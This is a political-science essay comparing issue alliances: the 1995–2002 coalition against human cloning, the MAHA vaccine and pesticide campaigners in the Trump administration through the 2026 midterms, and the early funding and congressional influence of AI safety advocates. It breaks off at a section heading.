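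In May 1995 Rifkin brought together 180 Catholic, Protestant, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist leaders to demand a halt to patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals. The Roanoke Times' *Religious Leaders Speak Against Patenting Genes* (1995) reported that they sent their statement to every member of Congress, though nobody had introduced a bill. *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995), in the trade newsletter BioCentury, suggested that the group had recruited so widely partly because some of its statements were ambiguous. A year later, BioCentury's *Rifkin weaves a new tangled web* (1996) noted that the promised legislation had still not appeared. Rifkin had shown that he could collect signatures from people who agreed on little else, but not that they would work for a particular law.

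### The House votes for a full ban

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. The egg can then grow into an embryo with almost the same genes as the animal that supplied the cell. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had produced a sheep, Dolly, this way. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a womb to produce a baby. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Scientists hoped to use these cells to grow replacement tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

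Nearly everyone in Congress opposed reproductive cloning, but members disagreed about cloning for research. In February 1998 Senate Republicans tried to bring a ban to the floor and fell 18 votes short of the 60 they needed, as Seachrist reported for the newsletter BioWorld. In 2001 Representatives Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, proposed outlawing both kinds of cloning, with ten years in prison and a $1 million penalty. On 31 July the House voted 249 to 178 against a substitute that would have allowed research cloning (Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300* (2001)). It then passed the full ban by 265 to 162, with the support of 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents.

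*Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing, 2001) reports that activists on both sides of the abortion issue had lobbied for the bill that month. Wesley J. Smith, a writer who opposed all human cloning, counted 21 supporters of the ban who had voted for abortion rights at least 75% of the time (*Strange Clonefellows*, Washington Examiner). The bill would still have passed by 244 to 183 if all 21 had switched sides, so the left-wing activists had added to a majority that already existed. Their help seemed likely to matter more in the Senate, which Democrats controlled.

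### Embryos, eggs and patents

On 23 January 2002 Rifkin published a statement in which more than sixty progressives supported legislation against both kinds of cloning. They included the historian Howard Zinn, the novelist Norman Mailer, the writer Naomi Klein and Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the feminist health guide *Our Bodies, Ourselves*. The signers objected to companies patenting embryos and feared a "commercial eugenics movement", according to the text in the Foundation on Economic Trends' *Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021). They also warned that a market for eggs would tempt women into risky hormone treatment and surgery. A Massachusetts company that announced the first cloned human embryos in November 2001 had already paid seven women $3,000 to $5,000 for their eggs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*.

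Anti-abortion groups had a different objection. The legislative director of the National Right to Life Committee told Fenoglio that their purpose was to oppose "the destruction of the embryo". In the Senate their main ally was Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, who sponsored a near copy of the House bill with Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat. Brownback also used the left's arguments, telling senators that research cloning would exploit women and serve only the rich. But in the same speech he called a one-celled embryo "an inviolable human person" (Congressional Record (2002)). Abortion-rights groups feared this kind of claim. Rosemary Dempsey of the Center for Reproductive Law and Policy had said her group would oppose any cloning bill that put fetal rights above women's rights.

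The partners also disagreed about how long a ban should last. Norsigian wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning but only a five-year moratorium on research. In March 2002 the Center for Genetics and Society, a group in Oakland that supported abortion rights, sent senators a letter from 100 signers who wanted an indefinite moratorium on research (Center for Genetics and Society's *Coalition urges ban all human cloning*). A moratorium could end once the government had rules for egg donors and companies, but people who thought the research killed a person would object to it under any rules.

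Each partner also knew that it could embarrass the other. One supporter of the ban told Fenoglio that "when the Religious Right comes out, Democrats get scared". By April 2002 the National Right to Life Committee and similar groups were playing down their role so that their new allies could approach liberal senators, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002). The groups coordinated by email and in small meetings. But on 5 March Rifkin had joined Brownback, Landrieu, a United Methodist official and a vice president of the conservative Family Research Council at a news conference (Sen. Sam Brownback's *Broad Coalition Supports Brownback-Landrieu Cloning Ban* (2002)).

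*Fusion Biopolitics*, an essay in The Nation, predicted that such alliances would last. It argued that both groups valued life for its own sake, while their opponents valued it for its usefulness. It also argued that biotechnology would increasingly separate conservatives from free-marketeers and left-wing activists from social democratic parties.

### The left objects

Many on the left were angry, and some of Rifkin's signers were embarrassed. *Sins of Petition*, an article in The American Prospect, a liberal magazine that favoured research cloning, quotes several signers backing away from his petition. Zinn asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing because he "didn't really know the issues". The political scientist Benjamin Barber could not remember signing. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public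 Health Association, said he had misread the statement and signed a rival petition defending the research. Rifkin's foundation kept Zinn's and Barber's names on its published list, but Young's is not there.

Others left because of who their allies were. Brownback had boasted of his environmentalist allies on national television, and the National Right to Life Committee advertised that environmental and women's health organisations supported his bill. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew from the Center for Genetics and Society's letter because, he said, "right to lifers" had misused it and changed its political meaning. Michael Walzer, the editor of the left-wing journal *Dissent*, had known what he was signing but came to think the letter put him too close to Brownback.

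Feminists were divided from the start. Norsigian recruited Klein and the biologist Ruth Hubbard, but the columnist Katha Pollitt called Norsigian's belief that cloning seriously threatened women "nutty". Several abortion-rights activists did not want Norsigian to seem to speak for them. Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace joined the campaign against cloning, while Planned Parenthood, the National Organization for Women and the Sierra Club stayed out. The alliance therefore had well-known supporters on the left but lacked the organisations with the most members and influence over Democratic senators.

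Patient groups and scientists had a much larger operation than the left-wing opponents of cloning, who had only a handful of lobbyists. About 70 associations, companies and universities belonged to the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, and forty Nobel laureates wrote to Congress in favour of cloning for research. Republicans with anti-abortion records also supported it. Connie Mack, a former senator, lobbied for it, and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah announced his support on 30 April 2002 (The New York Times' *Key Republican Backs Cloning in Research* (2002)).

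### Why neither Senate bill passed

Brownback's first attempt to get a vote shows how bundling can work against an alliance. In late 2001, he and other Republicans attached a six-month moratorium on cloning to a bill about railway workers' pensions, together with a plan environmentalists strongly disliked, to drill for oil in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania said the combination was meant to "pick up supporters" for both ideas. The Senate voted 94 to 1 not to force a vote on cloning (California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*). Many senators who opposed cloning must have voted with the majority, so the result is weak evidence of how much support a ban had.

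The rival bill came from the Democrats Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein and the Republicans Hatch and Arlen Specter. It would have made reproductive cloning a crime with a ten-year sentence and left research cloning legal. In a Senate speech, Kennedy compared fears about research cloning to 1970s fears about recombinant DNA, which had since produced treatments for strokes and leukaemia (Congressional Record's *Cloning* (2002)).

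By June 2002 the Senate was about evenly divided, with about 12 members undecided, and either bill needed 60 votes. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, wanted the Senate to vote first on Brownback's bill. Brownback refused because, if his bill failed, its supporters might then vote for the Kennedy–Feinstein bill to pass at least some restriction (California Healthline, *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*). He tried instead to amend a terrorism insurance bill to ban patents on human embryos and cloning methods. On 18 June the Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate on the insurance bill, which shut out his amendment (Russo, *Cloning ban delayed*).

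Senators could still have banned reproductive cloning, which both bills prohibited. But anti-abortion groups called the narrower bill a "clone and kill" law because it let scientists make cloned embryos but not let them develop. The health secretary said he would advise Bush to veto such a bill (NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning*). According to *Case Overview, Human Cloning*, a political science case study, having no law bothered supporters of research cloning less than it bothered their opponents, because the research stayed legal. Both camps therefore preferred no law to the other's bill.

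This left Brownback's progressive allies in an awkward position. In its letter, the Center for Genetics and Society had asked first for a ban on reproductive cloning. The Kennedy–Feinstein bill contained one, but Brownback preferred no law to that bill. In July 2002, after the Senate had turned to other business, the President's Council on Bioethics proposed something closer to what the Center wanted. The council unanimously favoured a ban on reproductive cloning and voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning.

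### Stem cells and the 2004 election

The argument soon shifted from cloning to stem cells, most of which came from embryos left over at fertility clinics. In August 2001 Bush had limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2004, promised more money and invoked Ronald Reagan, who had died that June after suffering from Alzheimer's disease (Los Angeles Times' *Kerry Invokes Reagan’s Name in Stem-Cell Plea*). Reagan's son Ron told the Democratic convention that the subject should have nothing to do with partisanship, then asked viewers to "cast a vote for embryonic stem-cell research".

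In 2004, Californians voted on Proposition 71, which would let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, including research cloning. The state Republican Party and the Catholic Church opposed it. So did the Pro-Choice Alliance Against Prop 71, whose members supported embryonic stem cell research in general but argued that the measure would not protect poor women from a trade in eggs and would give public money to biotechnology companies (Women's e-News' *California's Prop 71 Divides Debate on Stem Cells* (2004)). In the official ballot arguments, Tom McClintock, a conservative state senator, and two others signed the main case against the proposition, and Norsigian and two other women signed the rebuttal to its supporters. The proposition passed with 59.1% of the vote (*Stem Cell Research. Funding. Bonds. Initiative Constitutional Amendment and Statute* (2004)).

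Voters were less divided by party than the campaign suggested. In California, Proposition 71 received about 7.02 million votes and Kerry about 6.75 million on the same day, so at least a quarter of a million people voted for the measure but not for him. Polls suggested that advertisements featuring the paralysed actor Christopher Reeve and an endorsement from the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, had given it enough votes to pass (Arab News' *California Backs Stem-Cell Research, 11 States Support Gay Marriage Ban*).

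Congress became more divided by party on cloning. When the House passed the full ban again in 2003, by 241 to 155, only 42 Democrats supported it (ProPublica's *House Vote 39*). They made up 23% of the Democrats who voted, down from 31% in 2001. A similar bill in 2009 had 60 Republican co-sponsors and only two Democrats besides Stupak, its author, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Republicans were less united on stem cells. A Republican Congress voted to lift Bush's funding limits, and he vetoed the bill in July 2006, the first veto of his presidency.

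### Did the alliance cost either side?

The alliance damaged the reputations of some left-wing signers, mainly because they had endorsed a criminal law without reading it carefully. There is little sign that it hurt the religious right. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, had warned in *Cloning Politics Makes for Strange Bedfellows* (1998) that Rifkin's "anti-technology, anti-capitalism agenda" would overshadow legitimate moral concerns about cloning. But Brownback used the left's arguments and endorsements while keeping his own bill.

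Those endorsements do not seem to have won him the senators he needed. The National Right to Life Committee aimed its advertisements about environmental and women's groups at the two Democratic senators from North Dakota. One of them, Byron Dorgan, introduced a bill in 2002 that would have banned only reproductive cloning. Another anti-cloning group bought television time in North Dakota and Georgia. Zell Miller, a Georgia Democrat, had a son with diabetes and supported Kennedy's bill for that reason. Dorgan and Miller might have taken the same positions without any alliance, but their choices suggest that the hope of a cure persuaded them more than warnings about eugenics did.

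A better explanation for the failure is that the partners agreed on little beyond a prohibition, and not even on how long it should last. An alliance like this is best suited to blocking legislation. But cloning was already legal, so stopping it meant passing a law, which the researchers only had to block in the Senate. This can't be the whole explanation, because in California the opponents of Proposition 71 needed only a "no" vote and still lost by 18 points. In both contests, cloning's opponents faced patients who had the sympathy of both parties.

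State legislatures could act without 60 votes in the Senate or a president's signature. By about 2013, seven states, including Oklahoma and the Dakotas, had banned all human cloning, and ten, including California and Massachusetts, had banned only reproductive cloning. California and Massachusetts also prohibited payment for research eggs beyond expenses, which met one of the feminists' demands without banning the research. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, using eggs they had bought for up to $5,000. Publicly funded laboratories in California could not use the cells.

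## Vaccine and pesticide campaigners in the Trump coalition

Campaigners against vaccines, pesticides and food additives joined the government, unlike the opponents of human cloning two decades earlier, who only lobbied it. Their best-known leader, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., endorsed Donald Trump in August 2024 and was running the Department of Health and Human Services within six months. Their movement, Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), got much of what it wanted on vaccines but very little on pesticides, where the administration sided with the manufacturers.

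### From Brooklyn to rural America

Suspicion of pesticides and food additives used to be more common on the left. Kennedy, then a Democrat and an environmental lawyer, helped a school groundskeeper win a 2018 verdict against Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup. Vani Hari, who campaigns against food chemicals as the "Food Babe", was a delegate for Barack Obama at the 2012 Democratic convention. The wellness promoter Gary Brecka told RealClearWire (2025) that this concern with health had been a mainstay of Democratic enclaves like Brooklyn until the pandemic spread it to Republican and often rural areas.

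Vaccine sceptics were more mixed, including wealthy Californian liberals as well as conservatives who disliked government mandates, and party made little difference to what most people thought. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school because of the risk to others, or whether parents should be able to decide against it even if that creates health risks for others. The requirement was supported by 86% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Republican support had fallen to 57% by March 2023 and 52% by October 2025, while Democratic support stayed at 85% or 86%.

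The gap between the parties had therefore already grown from 7 points to 28 points more than a year before Kennedy endorsed Trump, and it grew by only 6 points after that. The fight over COVID-19 vaccines, which a Democratic administration tried to make compulsory for many workers, is a much more likely cause of the growth than the alliance. The partisan divide over vaccines probably helped produce the alliance, because it gave Kennedy a large Republican audience.

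Pew's series does not extend into 2026, but an April poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026) suggests that vaccines had become a better issue for Democrats. In the poll, 41% of voters trusted the Democrats more to handle vaccine policy, while 25% trusted the Republicans more. Among Democratic voters, 52% said vaccine policy would have a major impact on their decision to vote, compared with 30% of Republicans.

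### Kennedy's endorsement

Kennedy ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023 and then as an independent. In the summer of 2024 he tried without success to meet Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, to discuss a job in her administration. On 23 August he suspended his campaign and endorsed Trump, whose slogan he adapted for his own movement. He had less bargaining power than a leader whom both parties wanted.

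Kennedy appears to have brought Trump relatively few votes. *MAHA Could Hold the Key to Winning Midterms* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, found that 4% to 6% of the people who switched to Trump in 2024 mentioned MAHA as a reason. If a fifth of Trump's voters were new to him, that would be about 1% of his total, or half a percentage point of all votes cast. Even if all of them would otherwise have voted for Harris, his lead would have shrunk by only about one point, and he won Pennsylvania, the decisive state, by 1.7. *MAHA’s Future Uncertain Following Midterm Blowout and Kennedy “Betrayal”* (Bragman, 2026) calls the movement "instrumental" in Trump's victory, which is more than Fabrizio's figures support.

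In return, members of the movement received offices they had never come close to holding. The Senate confirmed Kennedy as health secretary 52 to 48 in February 2025, and Trump made him chair of a new commission on children's health. Calley Means, an entrepreneur who blamed processed food and chemicals for chronic disease, became a White House adviser. His sister Casey, Trump's choice for surgeon general, failed to win confirmation after senators questioned her views on vaccines.

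### Vaccine policy

Kennedy's department oversees the agencies that approve and recommend vaccines, so he could change a lot without new laws. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. In January 2026 the agency began recommending that every child be vaccinated against 11 diseases, down from 17. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged his changes in court. Axios' *Trump-MAHA split complicates midterm agenda* (2026) reports that a White House spokesman cited the new schedule as proof that the administration would not back away on vaccines.

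Other people in the administration had doubts. Axios reported in February that the White House was weighing the anger of some MAHA supporters against the views of persuadable voters who did not share their scepticism, and that the officials more worried about persuadable voters seemed to be winning. Their concern was reasonable, since 61% of voters in KFF's April poll disapproved of the administration's vaccine policy and 38% approved. By June the administration was trying to move on from the vaccine controversies and talk about drug prices, according to Axios' *MAHA brand helps some candidates win GOP primaries* (2026).

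Like an executive order, the vaccine changes are easy to reverse. A future secretary could appoint new advisers and restore the old recommendations without a vote in Congress.

### Two reports on children's health

Kennedy had no comparable power over pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency decides whether companies can sell them and what their labels must include. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, sat on Kennedy's commission.

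Farm-state Republicans began applying pressure before the commission had published anything. On 20 May 2025, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi questioned Kennedy about reports that the commission would unfairly target farming. Kennedy promised that it would not, and said MAHA "collapses if we can't partner with the American farmer", according to eDairyNews.

The MAHA Commission's *MAHA report* (2025), published that month, criticised pesticides cautiously. It listed studies that linked glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, to cancers, liver inflammation and reproductive and developmental disorders. It noted that another weedkiller, atrazine, can cause birth defects in animals. It also described possible bias in research on a common pesticide, which 50% of independent studies but only 18% of industry-funded studies had found harmful. But it said that human studies were limited,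 that 99% of food samples tested in 2023 met federal limits, and that sudden changes in farming could harm the food supply.

Farm groups were outraged even so, and the administration moved to reassure them. In August Nancy Beck, a senior official in the Environmental Protection Agency's chemicals office, told sugar growers that "we know pesticides are vital", according to Farm Policy News' *MAHA Report Will ‘Respect’ Glyphosate Safety, EPA Official Says* (2025). The commission's strategy, released on 9 September, made 128 recommendations but included no new limits on pesticides and left out the May report's warnings about their health risks, according to Iowa PBS's *MAHA Strategy Released*. The May report had called for more research on glyphosate and atrazine, but the strategy proposed ensuring that the public had "awareness and confidence" in the government's existing reviews, as quoted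 in E&E News' *‘Make America Healthy Again’ strategy skirts EPA regs*.

Zen Honeycutt, the founder of Moms Across America, told The Hill that the strategy read as though "Bayer and Monsanto wrote it". CropLife America, which lobbies for pesticide makers, later called its campaign to influence the commission's findings its "most significant accomplishment" of 2025. Malkan (2026) reported this in *Pesticide lobby touts MAHA report rollback as its biggest win of 2025* for U.S. Right to Know, a group that investigates the industry. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to the companies that pay them, but the strategy did change in the direction CropLife wanted.

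Kennedy's allies did better on vaccines than on pesticides, even though restricting pesticides was more popular. In KFF's poll, 64% of adults, including majorities in both parties, said the government regulated agricultural pesticides too little. The share fell to 52% when the question mentioned that more regulation could raise food prices, but only 38% of voters approved of the vaccine policy. When MAHA voters had to choose one health priority for the government, similar shares picked re-examining vaccine safety (10%) and restricting pesticides (8%). The administration acted on the less popular demand because Kennedy had authority over vaccines, while restricting pesticides would have hurt farmers, who are among the most loyal Republican groups.

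### The order on glyphosate supply

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency has found under successive administrations that glyphosate does not cause cancer, as The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) points out.

On 18 February 2026 Trump declared elemental phosphorus and the glyphosate herbicides made from it essential to national security. The White House order, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026), invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry. The order cites military grounds, because phosphorus is used in smoke devices, incendiary devices and semiconductors, and agricultural grounds, because no other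 chemical can directly replace glyphosate. A single domestic company makes both products, and it cannot meet the country's needs. The order directs the agriculture secretary to secure supplies and forbids any rule under it that would put a domestic producer's "corporate viability" at risk.

Activists were angriest about the clause that gives producers "immunity". It refers to a section of the 1950 law that protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with government orders, which is narrower than immunity from claims that Roundup causes cancer. But the order came while Bayer was asking the Supreme Court to block such claims, so activists had some reason to see it as another favour to the company.

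Kennedy, who had helped beat Monsanto in court, supported the order, according to Scientific American. Alex Clark, a conservative influencer, received hundreds of messages from people who said they might not vote in the midterms because of the order (Mitchell 2026, *The MAHA Vote Could Decide the Midterms*). Clark thought about half of them would probably still vote Republican. People who write to an influencer are unusually committed, so their reaction may not have been typical.

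### The Supreme Court and Roundup's label

John Durnell of Missouri blamed his non-Hodgkin lymphoma on his long use of Roundup and sued Monsanto for failing to warn him. A jury awarded him $1.25 million. Monsanto argued that federal law preempted his claim because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning.

The Supreme Court agreed on 25 June 2026, by seven votes to two. States cannot add to federal labelling requirements for pesticides, and the Court held that a jury's verdict over a missing warning would do so. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, both Democratic appointees, joined the majority (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented along with Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee. Jackson wrote that the decision left Durnell "without a remedy for the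 significant harms he has suffered" (Michigan Public, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, 2026).

In 2022 the Biden administration urged the Supreme Court to turn away a similar appeal by Monsanto, and the Court did. In December 2025 the Trump administration urged it to hear the Durnell case and took Monsanto's side. Pesticide campaigners got less help in court from the Trump administration, whose coalition they had joined, than they had from the Biden administration. The change in the government's position may not have changed the result. Lower courts had disagreed about the law by then, which gave the justices a reason to take a case whatever the government advised, and the 7–2 majority did not depend on the government's brief.

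Trump responded to the anger by promoting regenerative farming, which aims to restore soil and often uses fewer chemicals (Etzel (2026), in *Trump boosts MAHA-style farming after movement suffers Roundup loss*). This response did not satisfy the activists, according to Horn-Muller (2026), in *Trump tried to appease MAHA’s fury over Roundup. It backfired*.

### The activists' revolt

By then many activists had also lost patience with Zeldin. They petitioned for his dismissal in late 2025, and that December he responded by promising a formal MAHA agenda for his agency. The agenda had not appeared by July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *EPA promised a Make America Healthy Again agenda* (2026). In *The MAHA moms who helped elect Trump are out of patience*, Hari told E&E News that the movement had expected an administration that would stand up to special interests and had got "business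 as usual".

Members of the movement also disagreed about its priorities. Calley Means wanted to concentrate on food and often clashed with White House officials who feared alienating the food industry. Other activists wanted Kennedy to concentrate on rolling back vaccine recommendations. Means resigned on 22 October, less than two weeks before the midterms, without giving a reason, according to the Associated Press' *Calley Means, a key MAHA advocate, resigns* (2026). Kennedy had promised an official definition of ultra-processed food by April, but the government still had not produced one when it announced new food proposals in August.

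Tony Lyons, who ran the campaign group MAHA Action, had warned in a February memo that Republicans were only "renting" MAHA voters. The memo also said the movement was there "to strategically support President Trump", which weakened the warning. Few voters were at stake, too. About 43% of voters in KFF's poll supported MAHA, and 8% of those put pesticides first, or 3% to 4% of all voters. Among MAHA voters, 72% approved of the administration's food policy. Party leaders can disappoint supporters like these without much political risk, and populist Republicans who want Trump to restrain AI companies may face the same difficulty.

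On 3 November 2026 Republicans lost both houses of Congress, and 24 MAHA candidates were defeated, according to Bragman. They included Zach Lahn, who had run for governor of Iowa. A $100 million plan to turn the movement into a Republican turnout operation had ended in cancelled rallies and unfunded candidates (SEJ's *MAHA Tried to Become a GOP Voting Bloc. The Midterms Ended That* (2026)). Activists told Mosbergen (2026), in *MAHA Supporters Say Trump’s Broken Promises Helped Democrats Win*, that anger over pesticides and vaccines had led some supporters to vote for Democrats or stay at home. It is unclear how many did so, and the activists had an obvious interest in persuading the party that ignoring them would lose it votes. The defeats do not show that the MAHA label hurt its candidates, because Republicans of every kind lost that night and the label had helped some of the MAHA candidates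 in their primaries.

### Kennedy's former colleagues

Kennedy spent nearly three decades as a lawyer with the Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the largest American environmental groups. In April 2024, while he was still running as an independent, dozens of the group's current and former staff signed a newspaper advertisement asking him to withdraw. Other environmental groups called him a conspiracy theorist and feared he would take votes from Joe Biden. This break came four months before he endorsed Trump, and his views on vaccines had strained these relationships for years.

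Kennedy's old colleagues still agreed with him about pesticides. NRDC's *The MAHA Commission Wants You to Stop Worrying About Pesticides* says the commission "got it right the first time" in May 2025 and attacks the September strategy for "extreme backpedaling". Honeycutt and other MAHA activists made nearly the same complaint. But the environmental groups and the MAHA activists could offer each other little help inside the government. The environmental groups' allies in Congress were Democrats, who were then in the minority, and the MAHA activists had tied themselves to an administration that had sided against them on pesticides.

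There is little sign that Kennedy's move turned pesticides into a partisan issue, as Al Gore's advocacy may have done for climate change. In KFF's poll, 31% of voters trusted Democrats more on the safety of food additives and pesticides, 27% trusted Republicans more, and 31% trusted neither. Without an earlier poll for comparison, it is hard to tell whether these figures had changed, but a coalition that includes both parties still seems possible.

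### Was it worth joining?

Defenders of the alliance argue that it achieved more in two years than campaigners had in decades outside government. Means described "historic policy and cultural change" in his resignation statement and said the movement was "in the first inning". Kelly Ryerson, a prominent campaigner against glyphosate, still praised him for "fighting the food battle" against corporate interests. David Mansdoerfer, a health official in Trump's first term, told Axios that many of MAHA's ideas would have champions for years, even as its influence on the executive branch rose and fell. MAHA supporters still held powerful positions in the administration after the midterms, according to PhillyVoice's *MAHA suffered heavy losses in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

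The record on food gives them some support. In 2015 Kellogg promised to remove artificial colours from its cereals by 2018 but did not. In April 2025 Kennedy's department announced a plan to phase out petroleum-based food dyes, and several large manufacturers, including Kellogg's cereal business, agreed to stop using them. Most of these agreements are voluntary, so companies could change their minds again. *Where the MAHA Movement Stands at the Midterms* (Knurick, 2026) describes a scorecard, published in October 2026 by a former Kennedy campaign adviser, that counted 37 broken promises and none kept. A score of zero seems too harsh, but the White House's claim to have delivered on MAHA's main priorities seems too generous.

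The defenders are clearly right about vaccines, if you share the campaigners' aims. Before 2025 the campaigners had been losing ground even where they were strong. California, for instance, ended exemptions for parents' personal beliefs in 2015. No outside campaign could have replaced the government's vaccine advisers.

They are wrong about pesticides, because campaigners had already won a lot from outside the coalition. After the 2018 verdict that Kennedy helped win, Bayer agreed in 2020 to pay around $10 billion to settle Roundup claims, and in 2023 began removing glyphosate from its American lawn and garden products. Those victories depended largely on lawsuits over missing warnings, and the Supreme Court has now blocked such lawsuits with the Trump administration's support.

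## The first allies of AI safety and the Republican reaction, 2022 to 2025

Unlike the vaccine and pesticide campaigners, who had voters to offer Donald Trump, the people who first brought AI risk into American politics had hardly any. They had money, scientific standing and, from 2023, the attention of a Democratic White House. These helped put AI safety policy on the agenda, but opponents later cited all three as reasons to distrust it.

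Republicans were already warier than Democrats of regulating AI in 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials that spring and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. The officials disagreed more about how the government should respond to AI than about AI's effects on the country.

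### Effective altruism and FTX

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Some of its members decided years before ChatGPT that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Their main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced its grants to several think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND, a research institute that advises the government, received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 to study AI and biological risks. Both friends and critics of the network told Politico that Washington had few technical experts of its own. The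 grants therefore bought a lot of influence over how officials understood AI.

The movement's most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. AI safety groups lost a rich backer just as politicians were becoming interested in AI. Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest donors to Democrats in the 2022 elections, though he later said he had secretly given Republicans about as much.

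The FTX scandal gave journalists an unflattering way to introduce the movement, which Politico described as "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". There is less evidence that it made politicians stop listening. By the autumn of 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of staff working for two Republican senators. A third Republican senator, Mitt Romney, said that testimony from a RAND researcher and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

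### The extinction statement and its critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and more than 30,000 people signed its letter. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

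The scientists gave the warning an authority that a donor's staff could not. The executives made it news, but they also raised the suspicion that companies were saying their own product might kill everyone because they wanted rules that only large companies could afford to follow. This roughly fits Jacobson and colleagues' study of state legislators, which found that both parties tend to accept academics, while technology executives can provoke opposition.

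Researchers who studied the harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination in hiring and policing, objected before Republicans did. They said the pause letter directed attention to speculative dangers, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Bristow and colleagues try to calm the quarrel between the two camps by pointing out that both wanted stronger regulation and supported many of the same proposals. They also warn that sorting people into hostile groups could politicise AI, as happened with climate change and COVID-19.

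Some of these critics had influence among Democrats. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that effective altruists' fears were "speculative science fiction". In 2023, then, the association with effective altruism probably hurt AI safety advocates more on the left than on the right.

### Fellows in congressional offices

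Politico focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and supported with nearly $3 million. Horizon paid the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had three senators leading on AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was proposing with the Republican Josh Hawley to require a licence for companies developing advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

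Critics saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a licensing system might protect both companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Horizon's director said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. That assurance was less convincing because Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, although the same document also promised ideological diversity. The senators' offices said that senators made the decisions, and Politico did not identify any provision that a fellow had changed.

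The story's political meaning shifted as it spread. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that an organisation tied to leading AI firms was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold Politico's report as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed philanthropic organization". The conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the complaint about conflicts of interest. The same grants could therefore make AI safety look like a front for industry or a project of the left. When Ronald Reagan accused the nuclear freeze campaign of having hidden foreign sponsors, the FBI found no evidence for it, but Horizon's funding was real, so its defenders could only argue about what it meant.

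### Biden's order

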